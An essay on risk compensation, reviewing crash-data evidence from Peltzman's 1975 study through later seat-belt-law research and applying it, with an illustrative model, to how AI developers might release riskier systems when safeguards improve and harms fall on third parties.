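# Risk compensation when the harms of AI fall mainly on third parties

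## Risk compensation and the question of who gets hurt

A driver who wears a seat belt is more likely to survive a crash, and may therefore drive a little faster. Economists and traffic researchers call it risk compensation, or offsetting, when people take more risk because a safeguard has made an activity safer. The belt doesn't protect pedestrians, so they are worse off if the driver speeds up, even if the driver is still better off on balance. A similar worry applies to companies that build AI systems. If safety improves, they may release systems earlier or release more powerful ones, while any harm would fall mostly on people outside the company.

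The idea of risk compensation goes back at least to a 1938 paper by Gibson and Crooks on car brakes, quoted in Vrolix's (2006) literature review, *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*. They argued that better brakes shorten the stopping distance, but that the driver soon learns the new distance and keeps the same relative margin as before. The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known test of the idea in 1975, reporting that American car-safety rules had shifted deaths from car occupants to pedestrians without lowering the total. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the effect. This somewhat overstates the agreement, since O'Neill and Williams wrote in 1998 that empirical studies had repeatedly refuted the theory.

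In Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the economist David Henderson recalls a family drive on which his young daughter wanted to unbuckle her seat belt to reach a book in the back. He let her, and slowed from between 65 and 70 miles an hour to 55. People who accept that a driver would slow down in that situation find it harder to deny that a driver speeds up once everyone has buckled in.

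### How much of the gain is lost

The *offset* is the fraction of a safeguard's expected benefit that is lost because people change their behaviour. Suppose engineers expect a new seat belt to prevent 100 deaths a year if everyone drives as before. If deaths fall by only 70, the offset is 30%. If deaths do not fall, the offset is full, or 100%. If deaths rise by 10, the offset is 110% and the belt has backfired.

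Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, draw these cases on one graph, with safety on one axis and "driving intensity" (speed, tailgating, chances taken at junctions) on the other. An airbag gives the driver more safety at any given intensity. He can keep the whole gain as safety, drive intensely enough to end up exactly as safe as before, choose a point in between, or drive so intensely that he ends up less safe than before. Theory alone does not settle which he will choose, so researchers have to measure it. Hause (2006), in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations*, derived exact conditions for an offset above 100% and found that stronger aversion to risk makes the offset larger relative to the direct benefit.

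Risk homeostasis is a much stronger claim than risk compensation, which doesn't require people to have a target level of risk. The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed that people do have such a target and adjust their conduct until the risk they feel matches it, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a set temperature. In the long run, these adjustments would offset close to 100% of a safety measure's benefit, unless the measure changed the target itself. Wilde's favourite example is Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply, then returned to their old rate within about a year. His theory can explain this, but temporary fear of unfamiliar roads would explain it equally well. According to Vrolix, the main criticism of Wilde is that he doesn't explain how people set the target or how anyone could measure it.

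### Compensation, moral hazard and transfer of harm

Risk compensation requires a safeguard and a change in conduct that the safeguard brings about. Two other things can produce the same injured pedestrian.

Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else pays for the loss. An example is a traveller who buys the full damage waiver on a hired car and then squeezes it into a tight parking space. The waiver does not make the car safer, but it means the hire company pays for any damage. In motor insurance, the problem arises because the insurer cannot see how carefully its customers drive, and so cannot charge them for carelessness.

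A plain transfer of harm involves no change in behavior. For example, a family might replace its small car with a heavy one and drive exactly as before. When two cars collide, the lighter one takes the larger jolt, so the family is safer and the people it hits are worse off.

A single purchase can combine all of these, as when a driver buys a heavy new car with airbags and comprehensive insurance, and writers on the subject often fail to distinguish them. Vrolix defines risk compensation and moral hazard separately but uses the terms interchangeably when discussing the evidence. The distinction matters both for interpreting that evidence and for choosing remedies. If pedestrian deaths rise after a safety rule, drivers may have sped up, or the cars may have become heavier or stiffer, and researchers cannot tell which from a count of deaths. A speed limit addresses how people drive but doesn't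 change the weight of the car. Raising the insurance excess gives drivers back some of their financial stake in the damage, but the car remains just as dangerous to a cyclist it hits.

The same test applies to AI companies. A developer that releases a riskier model because its new filters work well is compensating for risk. If it would have released the model even without the filters, because the public or an insurer would pay for the damage, that is moral hazard. If it keeps its old release schedule but secures its own network so well that thieves target a hospital instead, it has transferred harm.

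### When the risk-taker pays

Offsetting need not be a failure when the driver is alone on an empty road. At the workshop where Peltzman first presented his results, Henderson argued that being able to drive more intensely is itself a benefit, since among other things it saves time. A count of deaths leaves that benefit out. If the driver knows the danger, gains the time and would himself suffer any crash, then he has judged the extra speed worth the risk, and he is the person best placed to judge. A full offset would mean that the safeguard had let him drive faster without making him safer.

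This defence has two problems even if we ignore the risk to pedestrians. The driver may overestimate how much the belt protects him, and so drive faster than he would if he understood the risk. His crash may also cost other people money through the insurance pool, an effect that Gossner and Picard study for road safety in *On the consequences of behavioural adaptations in the cost-benefits analysis*. In principle, better information could fix the first problem and better-designed premiums could fix the second.

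Harm to a third party is a more basic problem. A third party is someone harmed by an activity who neither runs it nor buys from those who do, such as a pedestrian hit by a driver. The danger that the driver's extra speed creates for pedestrians is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide to cause it. The usual definition, as in *Private Map-Secure Reduce* (2025), a paper on data markets, adds that the third party did not consent. The pedestrian gets none of the time saved and has no say in the driver's decision. A 2006 post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, though otherwise sceptical of car-safety rules, accepts that if Peltzman's original paper was right, the costs and benefits of regulation fall on pedestrians and cyclists as well as on drivers.

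Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, make the contrast exact. Each driver's payoff in their model is f(x, x̄, θ), where x is the driver's own care, x̄ is the average care of everyone else and θ is the quality of the safety technology. Writing f₁, f₂ and f₃ for the effect on the payoff of a small increase in each of these, and f₁₁, f₁₂ and f₁₃ for the way the effect of own care varies with each, they show that better technology changes a driver's final payoff by

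f₃ − f₂ · f₁₃ / (f₁₁ + f₁₂).

The first term, f₃, is the direct gain with everyone's behaviour held fixed, and it is positive. The rest is the effect of other people's changed behaviour. When other drivers' care makes no difference to me, f₂ is zero and only the direct gain remains, so better technology always helps, however much people offset it. My own loss of care drops out of the sum because I had already chosen the level of care at which a slight change would make me no better or worse off.

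The result changes when several drivers with belts share the road. Other drivers' care protects me (f₂ is positive), belts make care less worthwhile to each of us (f₁₃ is negative), and the denominator is negative by an assumption that keeps the model stable. The second part is therefore a loss, and if it is large enough, even a free belt leaves every driver worse off. These drivers are all alike, so each at least has a belt's protection, but a pedestrian bears the loss without it.

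How far the driver takes the pedestrian into account depends on the *internalized share*, the fraction of the total harm that the decision-maker expects to bear through liability, lost business, fines or direct injury. Suppose a crash at a certain speed would cause 60 units of harm to the driver and 40 to a pedestrian, with no lawsuit to follow. The driver's share is 60%. A seat belt that halves the driver's injuries reduces the driver's harm to 30 and leaves the pedestrian's at 40, so the driver's share falls to about 43%. A safeguard that protects only the risk-taker therefore encourages speed and leaves a larger fraction of the remaining harm with someone else.

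For companies, the law further limits this share. Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose no more than they invested. If someone puts £5,000 into a firm that rents out bouncy castles, and a castle blows away and causes £500,000 of injuries, she loses only her £5,000. The firm itself is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court would award, so the threat of damages does not fully deter it.

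### From the driver to the AI developer

Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) applies the driving example to an AI laboratory. The developer corresponds to the driver, and speed corresponds to what Trammell calls capabilities, an index of how powerful a system is and how widely the developer deploys it. One can also include how early the developer releases it. His example of a safeguard is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. Trammell suggests that because this method makes a given model more reliable, it may also make some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, models than they otherwise would. He does not claim to have measured this effect.

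An AI company's customers are like passengers in a car, since they chose to use the product, and everyone else is like a pedestrian. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of sexual images made of a real person without consent, where the victim bears psychological and social costs and may never have used the product. The report adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Developers don't pay for harm that is spread thinly over many people or hard to trace because nobody charges them for it, and they couldn't pay for catastrophic harm because it would exceed any company's resources. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the standard economic point that firms keep the gains from frontier development but leave the costs of catastrophic risk out of their decisions to release and scale up.

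Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, make a related argument that doesn't require anyone to become less careful. They describe a climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk. The chalk would only let her get higher before she falls, so it is kinder to refuse. They argue that a safety measure does similar harm if it postpones an AI system's first failure until the system is more powerful. The argument depends on the premise that failure is certain, which is a lot to assume. The analogy also leaves out third parties, because the climber falls alone, whereas most of the people hurt by an AI failure would be bystanders.

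One of the weakest points in the comparison with driving is that a driver decides alone, whereas a release date is set by a company in which the engineers who know a safeguard best may have little say. It is not obvious whether an organization "feels safer". Still, some of the conditions for risk compensation seem to hold. The traffic researcher James Hedlund held that people compensate for a safeguard only if they notice it, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behaviour, and they are free to do so. A developer knows about its own safeguards, and competition gives it a motive. Its freedom depends on how tightly the law restricts it.

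Another difficulty is that AI developers get plenty of feedback about wrong answers but almost none about catastrophes. A driver learns within a day what new brakes can do. Studies that Vrolix reviews found more offsetting for devices like brakes, which change how the car handles, than for airbags, which most drivers never see deploy. An AI developer must use tests and forecasts to estimate how much safety margin a safeguard has added, and an error in that estimate can go uncorrected for a long time.

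A large enough disaster would also kill the developer's own staff. Their deaths would be a minute fraction of the total, so the internalized share of the harm would be tiny, but each of them would have as much to lose as any driver, which ought to produce some caution. However, one of the experts quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, points out that every employee of one developer is also in danger from the recklessness of all the others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formalizes the problem. If a catastrophe would ruin both rivals equally whichever of them caused it, that harm cancels out when either one decides whether to go first, so a personal stake restrains competing developers less than it restrains a lone driver.

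*Restraint* here means the gap between the speed or capability a developer chooses and what it would choose if harm did not matter to it. An airline pilot has little to gain from flying recklessly, so safer aircraft mostly stay safer. A racing driver, by contrast, is holding back a great deal and will go somewhat faster with a better helmet. Trammell thought in 2024 that AI developers were holding back rather little, so compensation would offset little of the benefit of safety work for the time being. Trammell also thought this could change as systems became more powerful and dangerous.

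His point separates how much risk a developer takes from how much of a safety gain it gives back. The two are easily confused, and both need to be asked about when a developer's mistakes fall mainly on other people. In an invented example, a developer that cares nothing for outsiders runs at full speed, with a 10% chance of disaster. A safeguard halves the danger at any given speed. The developer cannot go any faster, so the chance falls to 5% and the offset is zero. A second developer expects to pay for much of the harm, so it goes more slowly and runs a 2% chance. The same safeguard would bring this to 1%, but the developer speeds up a little and ends at 1.6%, an offset of 60%. It has given back more than half of the gain but is still much safer than the first developer.

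## What crash data show about protected drivers and pedestrians

### Peltzman's 1975 study

In the mid to late 1960s, the American government began to require safety devices in new cars. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023) lists seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a penetration-resistant windscreen, a padded instrument panel and a dual braking system. The first four protect people inside the car in a crash. Dual brakes may also protect pedestrians, because the car can still stop if half the system fails.

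Engineering studies implied that without these devices the country would have 20% more road deaths a year. To test this, Peltzman had to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. He used an equation that related the death rate over time to economic conditions and other influences, then compared its prediction with actual deaths under regulation. If the devices had worked as the engineers expected, actual deaths would have been well below the prediction. Peltzman later recalled that his research assistant made the comparison and couldn't find any benefit. Peltzman also ran cross-sectional analyses, which compare different places in the same period.

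Peltzman concluded in 1975 that the offsets to the safety gains from car regulation were virtually complete. Deaths of car occupants had fallen somewhat, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists had died, and there had been more non-fatal accidents. He attributed these increases to more intense driving. His offsets also included the safety that buyers would have demanded without any law. If half of all motorists would have bought belts anyway, a law that requires belts adds only half the protection an engineer might credit it with, even if nobody drives faster.

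The result Peltzman put forward "most confidently" was that regulation had not affected the overall highway death rate, which is not a claim about pedestrians in particular. He was more cautious about behaviour in his version for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) claimed only that the evidence broadly fitted some increase in risk-taking. He later remembered the result differently, as more accidents, each less harmful, with no net change in the number of drivers killed. Pedestrians are worse off in both this account and the 1975 paper, but only in the 1975 paper do drivers keep some of their safety gain.

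### The early critics

Joksch objected to nearly every step of Peltzman's analysis in Joksch and Peltzman (1976), *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, which prints his critique together with Peltzman's reply. He argued that Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily, that some were correlated with one another, and that important factors were missing. He rebuilt the time-series equations and found them too unstable to be of any use for prediction. He also argued that the cross-sections did not help, because they disagreed with the time series about important factors, and that Peltzman's conclusions about young drivers did not match their actual involvement in accidents. He built a mock model of pedestrian deaths to show how easily a trend model can mislead.

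The instability matters most because Peltzman measured the benefit as the gap between a predicted death rate and the actual one, so any error in the prediction becomes an error in the estimated benefit. The engineers expected a gap of about 20%, and a poor prediction could be off by that much in either direction. Failing to find a benefit by this method is therefore only weak evidence that there was none.

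Projections of this kind also have to account for the long decline in death rates. Semmens and Kresich (1987), in *What if Everything We Know About Highway Safety is Wrong?*, put American road deaths at 18 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1925 and about 3 by the mid-1980s, a fall of roughly 3% a year. They are sceptical of safety mandates and ask why the trend didn't change when the mandates arrived. The question is reasonable, but a steady decline could also come from a succession of improvements, some of the later ones due to regulation, so the trend alone doesn't show what would have happened without the mandates.

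Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, criticised both Peltzman's theory and his statistics. Peltzman had assumed that drivers demand a certain amount of risk because intense driving saves time they can use to earn money. Robertson found no empirical support for this. He also objected to counting motorcyclists among the people outside the car, because if more people take up motorcycling, more of them will die even if car drivers behave the same. Once Robertson adjusted the model for the involvement of cars and motorcycles and dropped measures he thought misleading, the results favoured regulation.

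In *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981), Robertson later used more detailed records on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978 to compare regulated vehicles with unregulated ones, allowing for vehicle type and age. The federal standards were associated with far fewer occupant deaths per mile and somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists. He estimated the total reduction at about 37,000 deaths over the four years. Peltzman had found the opposite for pedestrians. Robertson's result doesn't rule out compensation, because some of the standards, such as the one on brakes, may prevent collisions, and that benefit could outweigh the harm from any extra speed.

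Economists who returned to Peltzman's approach also got different results. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some offsetting in time-series data, but the engineering effect of the devices appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offsetting. Peltzman now calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it, though he still defends its research question.

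### Why deaths outside the car are the test

If occupant deaths fall by less than engineers predicted, drivers may have compensated by taking more risks, or the engineers may have overestimated the reduction. Data on occupant deaths alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Deaths outside the car are more informative. A driver's seat belt can harm a pedestrian or cyclist only by changing how the driver behaves, so if belts make drivers careless, these deaths should rise as more people buckle up. This reasoning works particularly well for belts because they don't change the car's weight, shape or brakes. Peltzman's study covered a package of devices that included better brakes, which makes a change in pedestrian deaths much harder to interpret.

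Britain's seat belt law is an early case in which protecting drivers appeared to harm others. Semmens and Kresich cite a 1986 study in which Harvey and Durbin found that, after the law, deaths fell by 18% among drivers and 25% among front-seat passengers but rose by 27% among back-seat passengers, 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists. Semmens and Kresich also cite a 1985 article by Hamer that counts only people killed by the kinds of vehicle the law covered. On that count, pedestrian deaths rose by 14% and cyclist deaths by 40%.

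The narrower count is more troubling because it shows a steeper rise in pedestrian deaths among the vehicles whose drivers had just started wearing seat belts. If deaths had risen merely because more people were walking, one would expect exempt vehicles to have killed more pedestrians too. But this was one law in one country, and the figures also reflect anything else that changed on British roads at the time. The back-seat figure is also ambiguous, since some passengers may have moved to the back to avoid wearing a belt.

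Other studies of the period found a similar pattern. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) lists both Evans and Graham (1991) and Harvey and Durbin as finding significant increases in deaths outside the car. Evans and Graham compared American states, but their data covered only 1984 to 1987, when many states had no belt law or had barely begun to enforce one. Asch and colleagues (1991) found fewer deaths per accident in New Jersey after its belt law, but significantly more accidents.

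### Fifty states and fifteen years

Cohen and Einav had better data, covering all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. In that period, about 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 non-occupants (their term for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists) died on American roads each year. New York introduced the first state seat belt law in December 1984, and every state but New Hampshire eventually followed. Because the laws arrived at different times, Cohen and Einav could distinguish their effect from that of changes that would reach all the states together, such as a national campaign or a new generation of safer cars.

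They also had figures on how many people wore belts, mostly from observers posted at road junctions. These figures help because, in the theory, drivers respond to wearing a belt, so a law that nobody obeys should not change how they drive.

Comparisons based on belt use can mislead, however, because people choose whether to wear a belt and are more likely to do so where driving is dangerous. For example, a state with icy mountain roads might have more deaths, including pedestrian deaths, than a flat, dry state, and more of its drivers might buckle up because they know the roads are bad. Someone comparing the two would find high belt use alongside high pedestrian deaths and might conclude that belts make drivers reckless, even if no driver had ever sped up because of a belt. Economists call belt use *endogenous* in this situation, meaning that the conditions that produce the deaths also affect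 belt use.

Comparing each state only with itself over time removes fixed differences such as mountains, but not changes within a state, such as a publicity drive for belts after a bad year on the roads. Cohen and Einav therefore used the laws as an *instrument*, something that changes belt use and affects deaths only through belt use. They first estimated that belt use rose by about 22 percentage points under primary enforcement, where police can stop a driver simply for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 points under secondary enforcement, where police must have stopped the driver for some other offence. They then estimated how deaths changed with the belt use that the laws had brought about, so that people who buckled up because the roads had become more dangerous didn't distort the comparison.

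The table converts their linear estimates into the change in deaths per billion vehicle miles if belt use rose from zero to 100%. Standard errors are in brackets, and the values within about two standard errors of an estimate are reasonably consistent with the data.

| Method | Car occupants | Non-occupants |
|---|---|---|
| No allowance for fixed differences between states | +2.6 (1.1) | +1.1 (0.4) |
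| Each state compared with itself over time | −2.7 (1.0) | −0.1 (0.4) |
| The same, with belt laws as instruments | −5.2 (1.9) | +0.7 (0.7) |

The last column of the first row shows a statistically significant rise in non-occupant deaths with belt use, which is weak evidence for Peltzman because the same method also makes belts appear to kill the people who wear them. That contradicts the laboratory evidence, so the method's estimate for pedestrians shouldn't be trusted either. Cohen and Einav suggest that this bias probably explains why some earlier researchers accepted the theory. Among them was Garbacz, who found little or no offsetting in 1985 but reported positive associations between belt use and deaths in the early 1990s.

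When seat belt laws serve as instruments for belt use, belts clearly save occupants, and their effect on everyone else is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effects on pedestrians alone and on the number of accidents in the 17 states with usable counts are also statistically insignificant.

The instrument would give biased estimates if states passed belt laws because deaths were rising, or ran general safety campaigns at the same time. Cohen and Einav reply that opponents of the laws argued mostly about individual rights and discriminatory policing, and that the legislative timetable largely decided when a law passed. They also found no significant trend in deaths before each law. This is reassuring, although it can't rule out a safety campaign that began along with the law.

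However, when they related the laws directly to the logarithm of non-occupant deaths, states that adopted primary enforcement from the start had about 8 or 9% more of those deaths, a statistically significant increase. The increase disappeared when they used the death rate itself. They concluded that something other than compensation must explain it, but didn't identify what.

### The same laws with data to 2019

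In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022; journal version 2024) repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data, during which 21 states upgraded from secondary to primary enforcement. They closely reproduced the original estimates, then checked them with a newer method. The older method can give wrong estimates when states adopt laws at different times and a law's effect grows over the years, because it partly compares states that are just getting a law with states that already have one.

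Primary laws reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9%. The drop came in the year a law took effect, with no sign of a decline beforehand, and it lasted. The effect of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the method. The main estimates for deaths among people outside the car are all small and statistically insignificant. In the year-by-year estimates for primary laws, these deaths are, if anything, slightly lower after a law than before it.

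The supplementary estimates are less clear-cut than the main ones, which give every state equal weight. When Anderson and colleagues weighted states by population instead, upgrading from secondary to primary enforcement was associated with significantly more non-occupant deaths in three of four specifications. In the data to 1997, the increase was about 0.5 deaths per billion miles, or 14% of the earlier rate, while occupant deaths fell by a statistically insignificant 0.2. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the upgrade caused more deaths among non-occupants than it prevented among occupants.

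There are good reasons to doubt this result. Only six jurisdictions had made this upgrade by 1997, and California is by far the largest, so the weighted result for those years may mostly reflect what happened there after 1993. With the data extended to 2019, the standard method gives a much smaller increase that is not statistically significant, although the newer method still gives a significant one. Cohen and Einav also estimate that adopting primary enforcement from scratch raises belt use by 22 percentage points, while upgrading raises it by about 13. If newly belted drivers endanger pedestrians, adopting primary enforcement from scratch should therefore harm pedestrians more than upgrading does, but the weighted estimates show no harm from it.

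In the logarithmic version, by contrast, the apparent harm comes from the laws that were primary from the start, and it is no longer statistically significant once the later years are included. A finding that shifts from one kind of law to another with the specification is too unstable to rely on, although a real effect could conceivably shift this way too, particularly with so few non-occupant deaths in the smaller states. The positive estimates are a reason to keep the question open, but they aren't strong enough to restore Peltzman's conclusion.

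### Racing drivers, heavy cars and automatic brakes

Drivers on public roads may not respond strongly to seat belts, because speeding saves them only a few minutes and risks a fine. Racing drivers, by contrast, are paid to go fast. The Fraser Institute quotes a 2010 study by Pope and Tollison of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. After NASCAR made head and neck restraints compulsory, serious driver injuries almost disappeared, but accidents per race went up.

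Drivers kept nearly all of the protection from injury, so the offset was close to zero for them. The change in behaviour could still matter a great deal to anyone near the track, who would face the extra accidents without such a restraint. Risk compensation may not explain the whole increase in accidents per race, since new cars or rules can also raise the number.

Heavy cars shift harm to the people they hit even if nobody drives differently, so they can produce the same pattern of deaths as risk compensation. Semmens and Kresich treat the higher crash rates of large cars as a sign that protection encourages risk-taking. That may be right, but the rates could also be higher because people who drive a lot, or drive badly, prefer large cars.

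*Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) criticizes studies based on police accident reports, using Anderson and Auffhammer's 2014 study of vehicle weight as an example. The chance of dying on the road is the chance of having a crash multiplied by the chance of dying in it. Accident reports describe only people who crashed, so they contain information about the chance of dying in a crash but almost none about the chance of having one.

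Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 in every 1,000 unbelted drivers crash in a year and a fifth of those die, which makes 2 deaths. With belts, only a tenth of crashes are fatal, but drivers take more chances and 12 in every 1,000 crash, which makes 1.2 deaths. Belts would appear to halve the risk of death in accident reports, which cover only people who crashed. The true reduction is 40%, because the extra crashes offset 20% of the expected benefit. Comparing injuries among people who crashed also misses the harm that matters to pedestrians, which comes from those extra crashes.

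For vehicle weight, this limitation matters less if the question is only what a heavy car does to those it hits. The harm shifts to others in the collision itself, so a researcher wants to hold the crash fixed. Maheshri and Winston would qualify even that, since drivers of heavy cars may have different kinds of crashes as well as more of them. They dismiss most work based on crash tests and accident reports as unable to identify causes. They think better of studies that compare whole states before and after a law, although such studies can answer only a narrow range of questions. Their criticism therefore weakens the evidence from belt laws less than it weakens most of the alternatives.

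They accept that drivers sometimes compensate. Both co-wrote the 2006 study whose graph of safety against driving intensity appears earlier. In their summary of that study, riskier driving appeared to offset the benefit of early airbags and anti-lock brakes. This result is much closer to Peltzman's original claim than anything in the research on belt laws. But it concerns different devices, and drivers who chose to buy those devices early may respond differently from drivers who are required by law to wear a belt.

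Driver-assistance systems may produce different results again. Maheshri and Winston cite their own 2025 work with Yu as credible evidence that even low levels of automation can reduce accidents and deaths. A fall in the total doesn't establish how much pedestrians benefit, and for these systems the pedestrian death rate no longer works as a test of risk compensation. Emergency braking that detects a person in the road protects that person directly, but if drivers rely on it and pay less attention, some of that protection is lost. The death rate shows only the net result, so in principle it could fall even if drivers compensated heavily.

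People in fully automated cars couldn't respond to added safety by driving faster or tailgating, because the car would do the driving. They would still decide where and when to travel, as Maheshri and Winston point out. They might therefore compensate by making more journeys in bad conditions, such as riding home through a snowstorm they would never have driven through.

### How large a shift the data leave open

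Peltzman's finding that harm shifted onto pedestrians is still disputed, and most of the better studies don't reproduce it. Their results don't prove that there is no such effect, and how strongly they count against one depends on how wide the uncertainty ranges around their estimates are.

In Cohen and Einav's linear model, each percentage-point increase in seat belt use saves about 136 occupants a year and adds about 18 deaths among non-occupants. The two-standard-error range for non-occupants runs from 18 fewer deaths to 54 more. At the top of that range, the extra deaths would offset 40% of the estimated 136 lives saved. In their logarithmic model, the central estimate is a slight fall in non-occupant deaths, and the upper limit would offset about a fifth of the occupant lives saved.

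Later data show a similar pattern. In Anderson and colleagues' main estimate, which uses data to 2019, states that adopted primary enforcement from the start had about 2 fewer occupant deaths per billion miles. Non-occupant deaths fell by 0.2, but an increase of up to 0.6 is within the margin of error. Non-occupant deaths would have had to rise by more than 40% to cancel the whole gain, and the upper limit is about 13%. A simpler coding of the laws narrows the range, with an upper limit of around 15% of the occupant gain or less. The main estimates for these laws therefore exclude a full shift of harm onto pedestrians by a wide margin, but most can't exclude a small one.

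Whether a rise in deaths outside the car is small depends on whose deaths are counted. Seven occupants die for every non-occupant, so a 13% rise in non-occupant deaths would barely affect the national total, which would still fall. But it would also mean about 600 more deaths each year among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom the belts do not protect.

Faster traffic could also harm people outside the car by leading some of them to stay at home or drive instead of walking or cycling, and pedestrian deaths might then fall. Cohen and Einav had no figures on how many people walk or cycle in each state, or how far.

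## A model of how offsetting depends on whom a safeguard protects

A seat belt protects the people in the car, better brakes also protect pedestrians, and a system that brakes for someone in the road mostly protects that person. Drivers have no reason to respond to all of these in the same way, and the crash data are too coarse to compare them. A small model of an AI developer can show how the response should differ if the developer weighs its gains against its losses. The model and its numbers are illustrative and describe no real company, so the directions and comparisons are informative but the exact sizes of the effects are not.

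### The developer's choice of speed

The developer chooses a speed x, which stands for how powerful a system it releases, how widely and how soon. It picks the x that makes this payoff as large as possible:

x − x²/2 − D₁x − sD₂x

The first two terms are the gain from speed. Each increase in speed adds less than the one before, and the gain peaks at x = 1, so a developer that ignored harm would choose 1. D₁ is the expected harm per unit of speed that the developer bears, including harm to customers it can't risk losing. D₂ is the expected harm per unit of speed to outsiders. The developer bears only a share s of D₂, so s is the internalized share of outsiders' harm, not of all harm.

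A little more speed gains the developer 1 − x and costs it D₁ + sD₂. It speeds up until the two are equal, which gives

x = 1 − D₁ − sD₂

or zero if that number is negative. The developer's restraint, the distance between its chosen speed and 1, is therefore D₁ + sD₂. Outsiders suffer D₂x, including any harm for which they later receive damages.

### One safeguard for each kind of victim

Suppose D₁ and D₂ are both 0.4. The table compares a developer that bears a tenth of outsiders' harm with one that bears all of it. The offset refers only to outsiders' benefit.

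| Safeguard | Speed (s = 0.1) | Outsiders' harm | Offset | Speed (s = 1) | Outsiders' harm | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.224 | – | 0.20 | 0.080 | – |
| Halves D₁ only | 0.76 | 0.304 | – | 0.40 | 0.160 | – |
| Halves D₂ only | 0.58 | 0.116 | 4% | 0.40 | 0.080 | 100% |
| Halves both | 0.78 | 0.156 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.120 | 200% |

Halving D₁ alone is the seat belt case. The developer faces less danger and goes faster, but each unit of speed is as dangerous to outsiders as before, so their harm rises by 0.08 whichever developer is involved. This row has no offset because the safeguard would not have reduced outsiders' harm even at the original speed. The developer with the small share sees its own harm fall from 0.224 to 0.152, even at the higher speed.

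Halving D₂ alone saves that developer very little, because it pays for only a tenth of the harm to outsiders, so it speeds up very little. The harm to outsiders falls by 0.108, compared with 0.112 if the developer had kept to its old speed. The developer that pays for all the harm saves much more from the same safeguard. It doubles its speed, which leaves the harm to outsiders unchanged.

A safeguard that halves both kinds of harm still helps outsiders when the developer's share is small, although they lose 39% of the expected benefit. When the developer pays for all the harm, the same safeguard increases outsiders' harm by half. Yet in every row of the table, outsiders suffer less harm from this developer than from the one with a small share, even though it compensates more for the safeguard.

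### Why paying for the harm increases the offset

When a safeguard halves D₂, the offset equals the percentage by which the developer speeds up. At the old speed, the safeguard would spare outsiders half of D₂ per unit of speed. Each extra unit of speed adds harm equal to the remaining half, so the fraction of the benefit they lose is the extra speed divided by the old speed. When both harms halve, the developer with the small share speeds up from 0.56 to 0.78, an increase of 39%, and the one that pays for everything speeds up from 0.20 to 0.60, an increase of 200%.

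The developer that pays for all the harm speeds up more because it was holding back more. Its restraint was 0.8, and halving both harms removes half of that. The other developer's restraint was 0.44, so it has less to give up. The first developer also starts at a lower speed, so any given increase is proportionately larger.

In this model, a safeguard that halves both harms backfires whenever restraint exceeds two thirds, whatever the source of the restraint. Suppose a developer bears none of outsiders' harm (s = 0) but faces great danger itself, with D₁ at 0.8 and D₂ at 0.4. It too goes from 0.20 to 0.60, and outsiders' harm again rises from 0.08 to 0.12. Similarly, a test pilot who gives no thought to the people in the town below might refuse to fly a dangerous aircraft but agree to fly a somewhat safer one.

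Better safeguards eventually help even in these cases, because the developer never chooses a speed above 1. If the safeguard cuts both harms to a quarter of their original level, the developer that pays for all the harm chooses a speed of 0.8, and harm to outsiders is back at 0.08. If it cuts them to a tenth, harm to outsiders falls to about 0.037. A modest improvement can therefore be worse for outsiders than either no improvement or a large one.

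The offset in the table is exactly 100% only because of the numbers chosen. If D₂ were 0.3 instead of 0.4, halving it would produce an offset of 50% from the developer that pays for all the harm.

### Caps on liability and small shares of vast harms

A law that caps damages protects the developer from part of its losses without making any system safer. In the model, the cap lowers s. If s falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and both harms are 0.4, the developer's speed rises from 0.40 to 0.56 and outsiders' harm rises from 0.16 to 0.224. A device that cut D₁ by 0.16 would raise both by the same amounts, though this would be risk compensation rather than the moral hazard that the cap causes.

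The cap also lowers the offset when D₂ is halved, from 25% to 4%. Yet with the safeguard in place, outsiders suffer more harm under the cap (0.116) than they would without it (0.100). A low offset can be a sign that the developer already had little reason for caution, so someone who measured only the offset might wrongly conclude that the developer had become more responsible.

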